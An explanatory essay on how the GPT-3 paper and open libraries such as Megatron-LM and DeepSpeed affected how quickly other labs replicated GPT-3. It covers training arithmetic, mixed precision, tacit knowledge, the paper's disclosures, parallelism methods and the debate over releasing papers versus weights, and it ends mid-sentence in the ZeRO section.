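# How the GPT-3 paper and open training code affected the speed of GPT-3's replication

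## What a lab needed to train its own GPT-3

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced it in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that this is ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model had, where "non-sparse" means that a model uses all its parameters for every piece of text. OpenAI published the paper but withheld the trained parameters, or weights, and the training code. A lab that wanted a model of this kind to study, alter or sell had to train its own.

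By the end of 2022, several labs had trained their own version of GPT-3. They had the GPT-3 paper to work from, and many also used training software that Nvidia and Microsoft had released for free. How much the paper and software helped depends on what training such a model involves.

### How a training run works

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and sets the model's parameters to random numbers. The model takes in a stretch of text, up to 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it always gave it a probability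 of one in a hundred.

The software then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. GPT-3 used a standard optimizer called Adam. The text used in one such step is a batch. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens for most of the run, so training on 300 billion tokens took roughly 100,000 steps. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's data, so that engineers can restart from it after a failure.

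None of this was secret in 2020, and a student can do all of it with a small model on one chip. It is hard at GPT-3's size because the model's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the Nvidia V100 chips that OpenAI used hold at most 32 gigabytes. OpenAI therefore had to split the model across chips, dividing both the sequence of layers and the matrices within each layer, and keep the chips synchronized.

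The amount of arithmetic follows from a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Brown and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. When the model makes its predictions (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to the gradient costs about twice as much, which adds 4. The formula ignores attention, the operation by which the model relates tokens to one another, because it usually takes less than a tenth of the total in models like these. For GPT-3 the result is

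6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP,

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (The paper's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³, from an unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters.)

A V100 has a theoretical peak of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A thousand of them at full speed would train GPT-3 in 29 days, but no real run comes close, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If the chips average 30% of their peak (30% utilization), the same thousand need 97 days. Software that keeps chips busy therefore saves months on a run of this size, not counting the time needed to write it.

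### What a follower had to have

A lab that set out in mid-2020 to match GPT-3 needed six things.

- It needed the conviction that scale pays, enough to commit the money. This was in dispute. The largest earlier dense model had 17 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues cite other researchers who had looked at the small gain from the latest doubling in size, 1.5% on a test of predicting a passage's last word, and concluded that more scaling was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the previous best on that test by 8 points.
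- It needed a recipe: the architecture, the mixture of data, the schedule, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose and training does not change.
- It needed software to spread one model over hundreds or thousands of chips.
- It needed the chips, with fast connections between them.
- It needed hundreds of billions of tokens of reasonably clean text. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering.
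- And it needed people who could keep the run stable for weeks or months.

A paper can give a lab the first of these and much of the recipe, and open training code can help with the software, but neither supplies chips. The people are the hardest item to assess because their work is the least documented in print. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors. Seven built the large models and the infrastructure for training them, and another six tuned OpenAI's clusters to run them efficiently, but the paper describes each group's work in only one sentence.

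### How runs fail

In a healthy training run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly for weeks. A loss spike is a sudden jump upwards. The loss often comes back down by itself, but in a divergence it stays high or climbs until the software is computing with infinities. Engineers then have to go back to a checkpoint and change something before trying again. They might lower the learning rate or skip the batches of text that came just before the jump.

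When training goes wrong, the cause is hard to find because a faulty chip, a strange batch of text, a software bug and too high a learning rate can all produce much the same loss curve. Small trial runs are of limited help because larger models need a smaller learning rate, as Brown and colleagues note. GPT-3's peak rate was a tenth of the one they used for a model of 125 million parameters. A full-size run is too expensive to use as a trial. When OpenAI's researchers found that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, they did not retrain the model because of the cost.

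One recurring source of trouble in attempts to match GPT-3 is how chips store numbers. A computer stores a decimal number in a form like scientific notation, with some bits for the exponent, which sets the range of sizes it can represent, and some for the digits, which set the precision. The traditional format, fp32, uses 32 bits. Two 16-bit formats take half the memory and allow faster arithmetic, and they differ in how they split their bits between exponent and digits.

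| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Gap between neighbouring values, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00001% |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.8% |

Training in fp16 is risky because of its narrow range. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) showed how to do it anyway. Their method does most of the arithmetic in fp16 but keeps a master copy of every parameter in fp32, and the optimizer updates that copy. The master copy is needed because fp16 can round small updates away. Just above 1, neighbouring fp16 values are about 0.001 apart, so 1 plus 0.0004 rounds back to 1. When they updated the fp16 parameters of a Mandarin speech model directly, its accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms.

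Their other main technique is loss scaling. Gradients tend to be tiny, and any value below 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) becomes zero in fp16. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by some factor before backpropagation, which multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor. It then divides the gradient by that factor before the optimizer updates the weights. An image-detection network that Narang and colleagues tested diverged without scaling, but a factor of 8 was enough to match the fp32 result.

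Too large a factor causes the opposite failure. Entries above 65,504 overflow and become infinite, and a single update with an infinite entry would ruin the parameters. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a procedure in which the software starts from a value such as 2¹⁵ and checks the gradient for overflow at every step. If it finds any, it skips the update and lowers the factor. After enough consecutive steps without overflow, it raises the factor again. An occasional skipped step does no harm. But if the gradient itself keeps growing, the software keeps lowering the factor until the smaller entries vanish and the model stops learning. Engineers who see the factor collapse know that something is wrong but not what, since the overflow may result from a fault in the model or the data.

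Most of this goes away with bf16. It has the range of fp32, so, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it needs no loss scaling. But it rounds more coarsely, which makes the fp32 master copy even more important. Labs could use bf16 only if their chips supported it. Google's own AI chips did, as did Nvidia's A100, which came out in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, but the V100 did not.

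Narang and colleagues reported in 2017 that their method for half-precision training needed no changes to hyperparameters, but the larger of their two speech models had 215 million parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many as GPT-3. The technique evidently still took work at GPT-3's size three years later. Brown and colleagues credit one OpenAI researcher with work on memory savings for half-precision training and another with experiments on ways to set the loss scale. Their appendix on training settings does not give the loss scaling that OpenAI settled on.

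### Knowledge that stays with people

Sociologists had studied the gap between a published method and a working result long before language models. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), reprinted with few changes in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), bases its argument on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly". The paper's example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can put into words. Learners must either pick up such knowledge by working with people who have it or create it afresh.

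The classic study is Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974). In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The project was small. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, including internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. People who knew all the particulars but had never built the laser could not teach others to build it.

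Scientists who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Often, though, the laboratories with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a British laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had meanwhile filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought that contact between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he also described a requirement that the circuit diagram left out, which was that the lead to the top electrode had to be short. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench,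 which made the lead too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Collins did not claim that building from published accounts alone was impossible, and he granted that a new experimental field suited his thesis unusually well. But the delay can be much longer than six months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements that Western laboratories repeated only after about 20 years, and attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

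MacKenzie and Spinardi studied a much bigger project, the development of the atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones might solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Within about three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because practical tasks, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles, were far harder than the physicists had expected. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The British took five years, even though several of their people had worked at Los Alamos.

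MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say that these durations are weaker evidence than they look. The copiers also had to produce their own plutonium, and they differed in urgency, money and equipment, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long the design alone takes. They also point out how much a latecomer gains without meeting anyone who has already built a bomb. A first success proves that a bomb can be built, and Britain's test in 1952 helped to change minds in France. It also shows which approach is safe to concentrate on. Ready-made equipment can replace some older skills, though Iraq bought a great deal of it before 1991 and still ran short of skilled people. Experience in a neighbouring field, such as civil nuclear power, also helps. For a lab following GPT-3, the counterparts would be the model's results, the published recipe, the open training code, and practice with smaller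 models.

Training code is easier to reproduce than a hand-filed electrode because it records knowledge explicitly, and a lab that downloads a working program has an exact copy. The lab still has to run the program on different chips with different data, and someone has to judge during training whether a spike in the loss will pass.

OpenAI could have written down much of what it left out, so that knowledge was not tacit in Collins's sense. The loss-scaling settings, for example, would probably fit in a few lines, but OpenAI did not publish them. A lab that had to rediscover them lost time that a published logbook could have saved. Judging when to abandon a checkpoint is closer to tacit knowledge, like riding a bicycle. Both kinds of gap slow a lab down, but publishing more can close only the first.

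### What counts as a shorter path

To say that published material shortened a lab's path is to compare two delays:

time saved = delay without the material − actual delay

Suppose a lab finished its model 24 months after May 2020, and would have needed 33 months if OpenAI had published nothing. The paper then saved it 9 months. Only the 24 months is on record, so the 33 has to be inferred. The best evidence for it comes from labs that worked without a given piece of help, but those labs also differed in chips, money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi found a similar weakness in the evidence from nuclear weapons programmes.

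The lab in the imagined case could also still have read earlier papers on smaller models, and other people might have reached the same result soon afterwards. Collins noticed that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the second, more advanced version of the laser. The paper and the open code need separate estimates, because a lab could have had one without the other. The paper could matter a great deal even to a lab that already knew how to train large models, if its managers agreed to pay for one because of the paper's results.

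A comparison also needs a threshold for what counts as a replication, and a dense model of at least 100 billion parameters is a workable one. At that size a lab has to work out how to split the model over many chips, and the threshold leaves out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Size alone can mislead, though, because training compute also depends on the number of tokens. In the compute table of Brown and colleagues, a GPT-3 variant with 2.65 billion parameters took nearly the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, an older model with 355 million parameters that saw almost seven times as many tokens. A lab could also meet the threshold with a tenth of GPT-3's compute by training 175 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Its model would be much weaker, and its engineers would have had to keep the run stable for only a tenth as many tokens. A comparison should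 therefore list each model's training compute next to its size, with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP as the reference.

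## What the GPT-3 paper disclosed and what it left out

Brown and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3 in only a few pages of a long paper and give most of the space to test results. Some of the training details are precise enough to copy straight into a configuration file, but in other places they name a technique without giving any details.

### Settings to copy

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers that share one design. In each layer, a feedforward network follows the attention operation and processes each token separately. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token between layers. Each layer runs many small attention operations, called heads, side by side. For the model with 175 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues give these values:

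| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 96 |
| Width | 12,288 |
| Attention heads per layer | 96, each 128 wide |
| Feedforward width | 49,152 (four times the width) |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens, rising linearly from about 32,000 at the start |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning-rate schedule | linear warmup over 375 million tokens, cosine decay to a tenth of the peak over 260 billion, then constant |
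| Adam optimizer | β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |
| Weight decay (a slight pull of parameters towards zero) | 0.1 |

The architecture can be checked against the parameter count. Attention accounts for 4 × width² parameters in each layer and the feedforward network for 8 × width², so the 96 layers have

12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

parameters. The vectors that stand for individual tokens supply most of the rest.

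Several training settings help keep a run stable. During warmup, the learning rate climbs from near zero, which keeps updates small while the parameters are still close to random. Gradient clipping caps the length of the whole gradient vector at 1, so if an unusual batch produces a gradient of length 5, the software divides every entry by 5.

The GPT-3 paper's appendix gives the value of Adam's β2 setting, 0.95, but no reason for choosing it over the usual default of 0.999. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, then multiplies the result by the learning rate to get the step. β2 sets how far back the average square reaches, which is about 20 steps at 0.95 and about 1,000 at 0.999. If a parameter's gradient has been close to zero and suddenly becomes large,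 the next step is about 3.2 times the learning rate with the default, but only about 0.45 times with 0.95. A lab that kept the default would therefore have taken much larger steps in response to the kind of jump that can start a loss spike.

Anyone who copied these hyperparameters got the results of OpenAI's tuning without repeating it. This matters most for the learning rate, because small trial runs can't determine the best value for a large model.

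The GPT-3 paper's description of the batch-size schedule is incomplete. The appendix gives a range of 4 to 12 billion tokens for the batch size to reach its full value, "depending on the model size", but does not match lengths to models. This also leaves the number of steps in the learning-rate warmup uncertain. The warmup lasts 375 million tokens, which would be only 117 steps at full batch size. Because the batches start so small, it takes about 2,900 steps if the batch size rises over 4 billion tokens and about 5,300 if it rises over 12 billion. Either choice would probably work, but someone replicating the model could not be sure of matching what OpenAI did.

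### The training text

The data mixture is also explicit, at least in its proportions.

| Dataset | Share of training | Passes during training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

OpenAI deliberately repeated the text it considered best and used less than half of the filtered web text. (The WebText2 row does not add up. A 22% share is 66 billion tokens, which would be about 3.5 passes through 19 billion.)

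Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, most of them poor training material. To filter it, Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish curated text, such as WebText and Wikipedia, from raw Common Crawl. The classifier scored every document between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether the document stayed. From the formula in their appendix, the chance of keeping a document is

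(2 − score)⁻⁹

A document that scored 1 always stayed, one that scored 0.9 stayed 42% of the time, and one that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance of staying. This randomness let in some text that did not resemble the curated examples. OpenAI also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the datasets by a tenth on average.

A lab could quickly rebuild this filtering procedure, but not the dataset it produced. OpenAI trained the classifier to recognize good text partly on its own collections. It built WebText2 by scraping links over a longer period than it had for GPT-2. The books were harder still to reproduce, because Brown and colleagues describe Books1 and Books2 as "two internet-based books corpora" without identifying them, although the two made up 16% of the training text. Groups replicating GPT-3 had to find their own substitutes, so no replication could be exact.

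### What a follower had to work out

The largest gap is the software. The paper includes no code and has only two sentences on how OpenAI divided the model among chips. Brown and colleagues disclose only that they split both the layers and the matrices, and that they chose the arrangement to limit the data passing between machines. Another lab would have to work out most of the engineering itself. For example, it could cut every matrix into 8 pieces and the stack into 12 groups of layers, or use 16 pieces and 6 groups, and the choice affects how long chips wait for each other.

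The GPT-3 paper describes the training hardware in one sentence, as V100 GPUs on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". It does not give the number of GPUs, the speed of the connections between them, their utilization or how long training took. Without those figures, a team replicating GPT-3 could not tell whether its own software was slower than OpenAI's.

The section on training and the appendix on settings also do not mention number formats, restarts from checkpoints, or instability. The credits show that OpenAI's staff worked on half-precision training, but a reader cannot tell whether the largest training run went smoothly or needed intervention every few days. This may have been the most serious omission for a lab planning staff and chip time, because a team that expected a smooth run and saw training diverge a dozen times could not tell whether it had a bug or whether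 such failures were normal.

Some other omissions hardly mattered, because followers could drop the part in question. GPT-3 has GPT-2's architecture with one exception: in alternate layers, attention is sparse and covers only a local band of tokens. Brown and colleagues do not give the width of the band. But sparse attention saved very little at this size. For each token, a layer's matrices need 24 × width² operations, while full attention over 2,048 tokens needs at most 4 × 2,048 × width. The ratio is

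2,048 / (6 × 12,288) ≈ 2.8%

so full attention in every layer would have added at most 1.4% to the arithmetic, since half the layers had it already. A layer with full attention can also use every token that a banded one can, which leaves little reason to expect a worse model.

Replicating GPT-3 also didn't require copying the exact shape of the network. OpenAI chose its layer counts and widths to balance the load across its own chips, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss was "not strongly sensitive" to them within a fairly broad range. A network with 80 layers and a width of 13,440 would have almost the same number of parameters as GPT-3. A lab with a different cluster had good reason to choose its own shape.

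### A ladder of smaller models

OpenAI trained seven smaller models alongside the full-size GPT-3, all on 300 billion tokens, and published the settings for each. The compute column below is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Batch (tokens) | Peak learning rate | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.07% |
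| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7% |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4% |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7% |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

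Having settings for every model size is arguably more useful than having them for the largest model alone, because a lab can test its code with little compute. At 30% utilization, 64 V100s can train the smallest model in about a day. The lab can then run the same public benchmarks and compare its scores with those in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which reports results for every size. If the lab's model does much worse, something is wrong with the code or the data, and the lab has found out using less than a thousandth of the compute for a full run. The loss is a poorer guide, because OpenAI measured it on held-out text from its own training mixture.

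The table has mistakes that someone copying it carefully would encounter. It lists a width of 5,140 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but 40 heads, each 128 wide, make 5,120. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it lists a width of 2,048, but 24 heads of 128 make 3,072. These look like misprints, and neither affects the largest model.

A more serious limitation is the gap between the two largest models. Each of the smaller models is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one below it, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the next largest. A lab could check its work against the published results up to 13 billion parameters, but then had nothing to compare against until it reached the full size. Splitting a model over many machines and keeping it stable are hardest in that range.

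### Evidence that scale paid off

Because the models in the ladder had nearly the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens, differences between them mostly reflect size. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that the loss follows a power law, falling as training compute grows. Brown and colleagues extended this curve by two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it.

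Some abilities improved much more abruptly with model size than the loss did. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got about half right. People could distinguish the smallest model's short news articles from human-written ones 76% of the time, but GPT-3's only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Researchers had not generally expected GPT-3's increase in size to avoid diminishing returns. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* of being surprised, like most people, that it had.

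### Was the paper or the model the sensitive release?

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's trained weights and, from June 2020, let approved users access the model through an API, which kept it on the company's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) attributes this partly to commercial motives and partly to fear of misuse, such as mass-produced disinformation. In an interview for Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an OpenAI staff member said that compute was the scarcest ingredient in GPT-3 and that a trained model is "like compressed compute". The staff member added that the architecture and training method were so close to GPT-2's that they "aren't that sensitive".

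Shevlane reports that some researchers who worried about advanced AI disagreed with OpenAI and saw the paper as the risky release, because it showed onlookers that large amounts of compute and data produce impressive abilities. They expected this to speed up the whole field and leave less time to prepare. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, called OpenAI's demonstration "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". He told Shevlane that most researchers had considered scaling silly before GPT-3, and that this had usefully slowed progress.

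OpenAI had considered the problem. A second staff member told Shevlane that the company held the paper back for some months and then aimed for "a really big, dull paper", packed with graphs and analysis. OpenAI did not announce it with a blog post. Because of the delay, OpenAI's lead over its followers was longer than it appears when measured from the paper's publication in May 2020.

Brown and colleagues describe their method as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. This seems to support OpenAI's position, since a paper without a new method has no secret to reveal, but it also strengthens the critics' argument. Because the method was familiar, rivals had no new technique to master, and they could conclude that size was responsible for the gains and that they already knew most of what they needed.

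How much of this was new is less clear. Dense models had already grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in about a year, and OpenAI had published its work on the power law in January 2020. The GPT-3 paper confirmed the trend at ten times the size and listed many things the larger model could do. Organizations approve budgets on this kind of evidence, even though it is weaker than a discovery.

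The two sides were also worried about different people. Leaked or published weights would help anyone able to run the model, a group that Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* puts at hundreds to thousands of people. The paper helped the much smaller number of organisations that could pay for a training run. So OpenAI could be right that the weights were the bigger danger for disinformation, and Leahy could be right that the paper did more to speed up competitors. Shevlane suspects that practicality also shaped OpenAI's choice, because people tend to find risk in the outputs they can control, and a lab can withhold weights much more easily than an idea.

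There is some evidence against giving the paper all the credit or blame. Shevlane found that Google searches for "GPT-3" in 2020 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper came out. Tweets about it rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The increase came as early API users posted demonstrations, the most popular of which showed GPT-3 writing working software. Public attention is a poor measure of what specialists knew, though, since researchers at rival labs could have read the paper in May. The demonstrations also could not explain the result. People learned from the paper how large the model was and how little else had changed.

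The recipe for GPT-3 can fairly be called "relatively straightforward", but carrying it out was not. Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2 before working on GPT-3, told Shevlane that GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging the parts together. GPT-2 fitted on a single chip, while GPT-3 had to be split across many machines. One person could not have managed this alone, and OpenAI had published only two sentences about it.

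## Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed: how the open training code works and what it saved

Two free software libraries eventually supplied most of what OpenAI left out about splitting a model across chips. Nvidia published Megatron-LM in 2019, and Microsoft published DeepSpeed in February 2020. Both extend PyTorch, a general open-source library for neural networks, to handle models too large for one chip. But some of the features that matter most at GPT-3's size only became public in the eleven months after the GPT-3 paper.

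### Where the memory goes

GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, but training needs eight times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, the paper behind DeepSpeed's main method, count what the chips have to store for each parameter when they train in half precision with Adam:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameter, fp16 | 2 |
| Gradient, fp16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the parameter, fp32 | 4 |
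| Adam's average of the gradient, fp32 | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, fp32 | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

For GPT-3 that makes

175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes,

enough to fill 88 V100s before the model has read a single token. The exact figure depends on the software. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, count 20 bytes, because they also keep an fp32 copy of the gradient. At that rate GPT-3 needs 3.5 terabytes.

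On top of this come the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the software needs again on the way back. Storing all of them is hopeless at this size. Large runs therefore keep only the input to each layer and repeat that layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. Smith and colleagues estimate what is left to store as

batch size × layers × sequence length × width × 2 bytes.

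With a batch of 1,536 sequences, GPT-3 would still need 7.4 terabytes of memory, more than everything in the table. A single sequence needs only 4.8 gigabytes, so the solution is to process the batch as many small microbatches, add up their gradients, and update the parameters once at the end.

Even then, a chip can run out of usable memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw large runs crash with over 30% of memory free, because the free space was scattered in pieces too small to use. DeepSpeed manages memory in a way that avoids this, so its users did not have to discover the problem themselves.

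The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds the whole model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients using an all-reduce, an operation that adds up lists of numbers from all the chips and gives each chip the sum. This speeds up training but saves no memory, since each chip still stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. According to Rajbhandari and colleagues, a 32-gigabyte V100 runs out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters, so a model with 175 billion has to be split across chips.

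### Cutting the matrices

Tensor parallelism divides each layer's matrices among several chips. It is hard to do this so that the chips rarely wait for each other, but *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced a neat way to do it for transformers.

Take the feedforward network. It multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

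Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB.

GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Suppose we split A by rows across two chips. Each chip has only part of the sum for every entry of XA, so the chips must add their parts before applying GeLU. If one has 3 and the other −3, the correct result is GeLU(0) = 0, but applying GeLU before adding gives about 2.99. The chips would therefore have to stop and communicate in the middle of the layer.

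Shoeybi and colleagues split A by columns instead. Each chip then has complete entries for its own columns and can apply GeLU without communication. They split B by rows, so each chip already holds the part of Y that is multiplied by its rows of B. Each chip's product is one term of the sum for Z, and a single all-reduce adds the terms.

Attention can be split the same way, because the heads are independent. With eight chips, each would take 12 of GPT-3's 96 heads and 6,144 of the 49,152 columns in the first feedforward matrix. Attention and the feedforward network each need one all-reduce per pass, so every layer needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

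All this took a few lines of code in an ordinary PyTorch model. Two earlier tools from Google, GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, required engineers to rewrite the model. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s. Each chip ran at 76% of the speed that one chip reached alone with a smaller model, or about 23% of the V100's peak speed.

Tensor parallelism breaks down when it has to cross from one server to another. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give the traffic per chip, for each layer and microbatch, as

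8bsh × (t − 1)/t

numbers, where b is the sequences in a microbatch, s their length, h the width and t the number of chips sharing the layer. For one GPT-3 sequence and eight chips, this comes to about 350 megabytes per layer. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections can carry it. The network between servers is much slower.

Rajbhandari and colleagues measured this problem by using the 2019 version of Megatron-LM to run a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers of 16 V100s each. Each chip ran at about 5 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), less than 5% of its peak. At that speed, a thousand V100s would have needed two years to train GPT-3. Rajbhandari and colleagues were developing a competing method, and their test model was almost five times as large as any that Shoeybi and colleagues had trained. But Nvidia's engineers came to much the same view. Narayanan and colleagues write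 that tensor parallelism alone works well up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight A100s and breaks down beyond that.

### Cutting the stack of layers

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive run of layers, called a stage. In the forward pass, a stage only has to send its output to the next stage. For one GPT-3 sequence, this transfer is about 50 megabytes in each direction, however many layers the stage contains, so a slow network can handle it.

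The cost is idle time. When a batch starts, the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch has passed through all the others. When the batch ends, the first stage has to wait for the last gradients to come back. With p stages, each chip sits idle for as long as it takes to process p − 1 microbatches. It works for as long as it takes to process m, the number of microbatches in the batch. The ratio of idle to working time is therefore

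(p − 1)/m.

With eight stages and an undivided batch, this ratio is 7, so each chip is idle seven times as long as it works. With 96 microbatches, it falls to 7/96, or about 7%. Idle time grows with the number of stages and shrinks with the number of microbatches, m, but a lab cannot raise m freely because a very large batch slows learning.

GPipe's schedule runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so a chip must store activations for all m microbatches. Narayanan and colleagues use a schedule that alternates one forward pass with one backward pass, so a chip never stores activations for more than p microbatches, or 8 instead of 96 in the example. They also give each chip two or more separate blocks of layers instead of one long block. Using two blocks halves the idle time but doubles the traffic between stages.

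To make room for that traffic, the code avoids sending duplicate data between servers. After the all-reduce, all eight chips in a server hold identical output, and in the plain version each would send all of it to the next server. Instead, each chip sends a different eighth through its own network card, and the receiving server puts the pieces together over its fast internal links. This raised speed by up to 11%.

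They recommend combining the methods by using tensor parallelism inside a server, up to the number of chips it contains, then adding pipeline stages across servers until the model fits, and using data parallelism for all remaining chips. For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, Nvidia's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* reports eight-way tensor and eight-way pipeline parallelism. One copy of the model then occupies 64 chips, each holding about 44 gigabytes before activations, and the batch is split among 16 copies.

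Even with unlimited memory, data parallelism alone could not have kept a cluster like OpenAI's fully busy. A batch of 1,536 sequences can occupy at most 1,536 GPUs, and Narayanan and colleagues put the number OpenAI used at roughly 10,000. The GPT-3 paper does not give this number.

### ZeRO's three stages

DeepSpeed's method, ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), removes the duplication in data parallelism. If 1,024 chips each hold a full copy of Adam's averages, 1,023 of those copies are redundant. ZeRO divides the stored data among the chips in three cumulative steps.

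In stage 1, each chip keeps the optimizer's data only for its own share of the parameters, updates that share, and sends the new values to the other chips. In stage 2, it also keeps only the gradients for that share. In stage 3, it keeps only that share of the parameters too, so the chips collect each layer's parameters just before they need them and discard them afterwards. The first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, while the third needs 50% more.

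The formulas of Rajbhandari and colleagues give these figures for GPT-3 on 1,024 chips:

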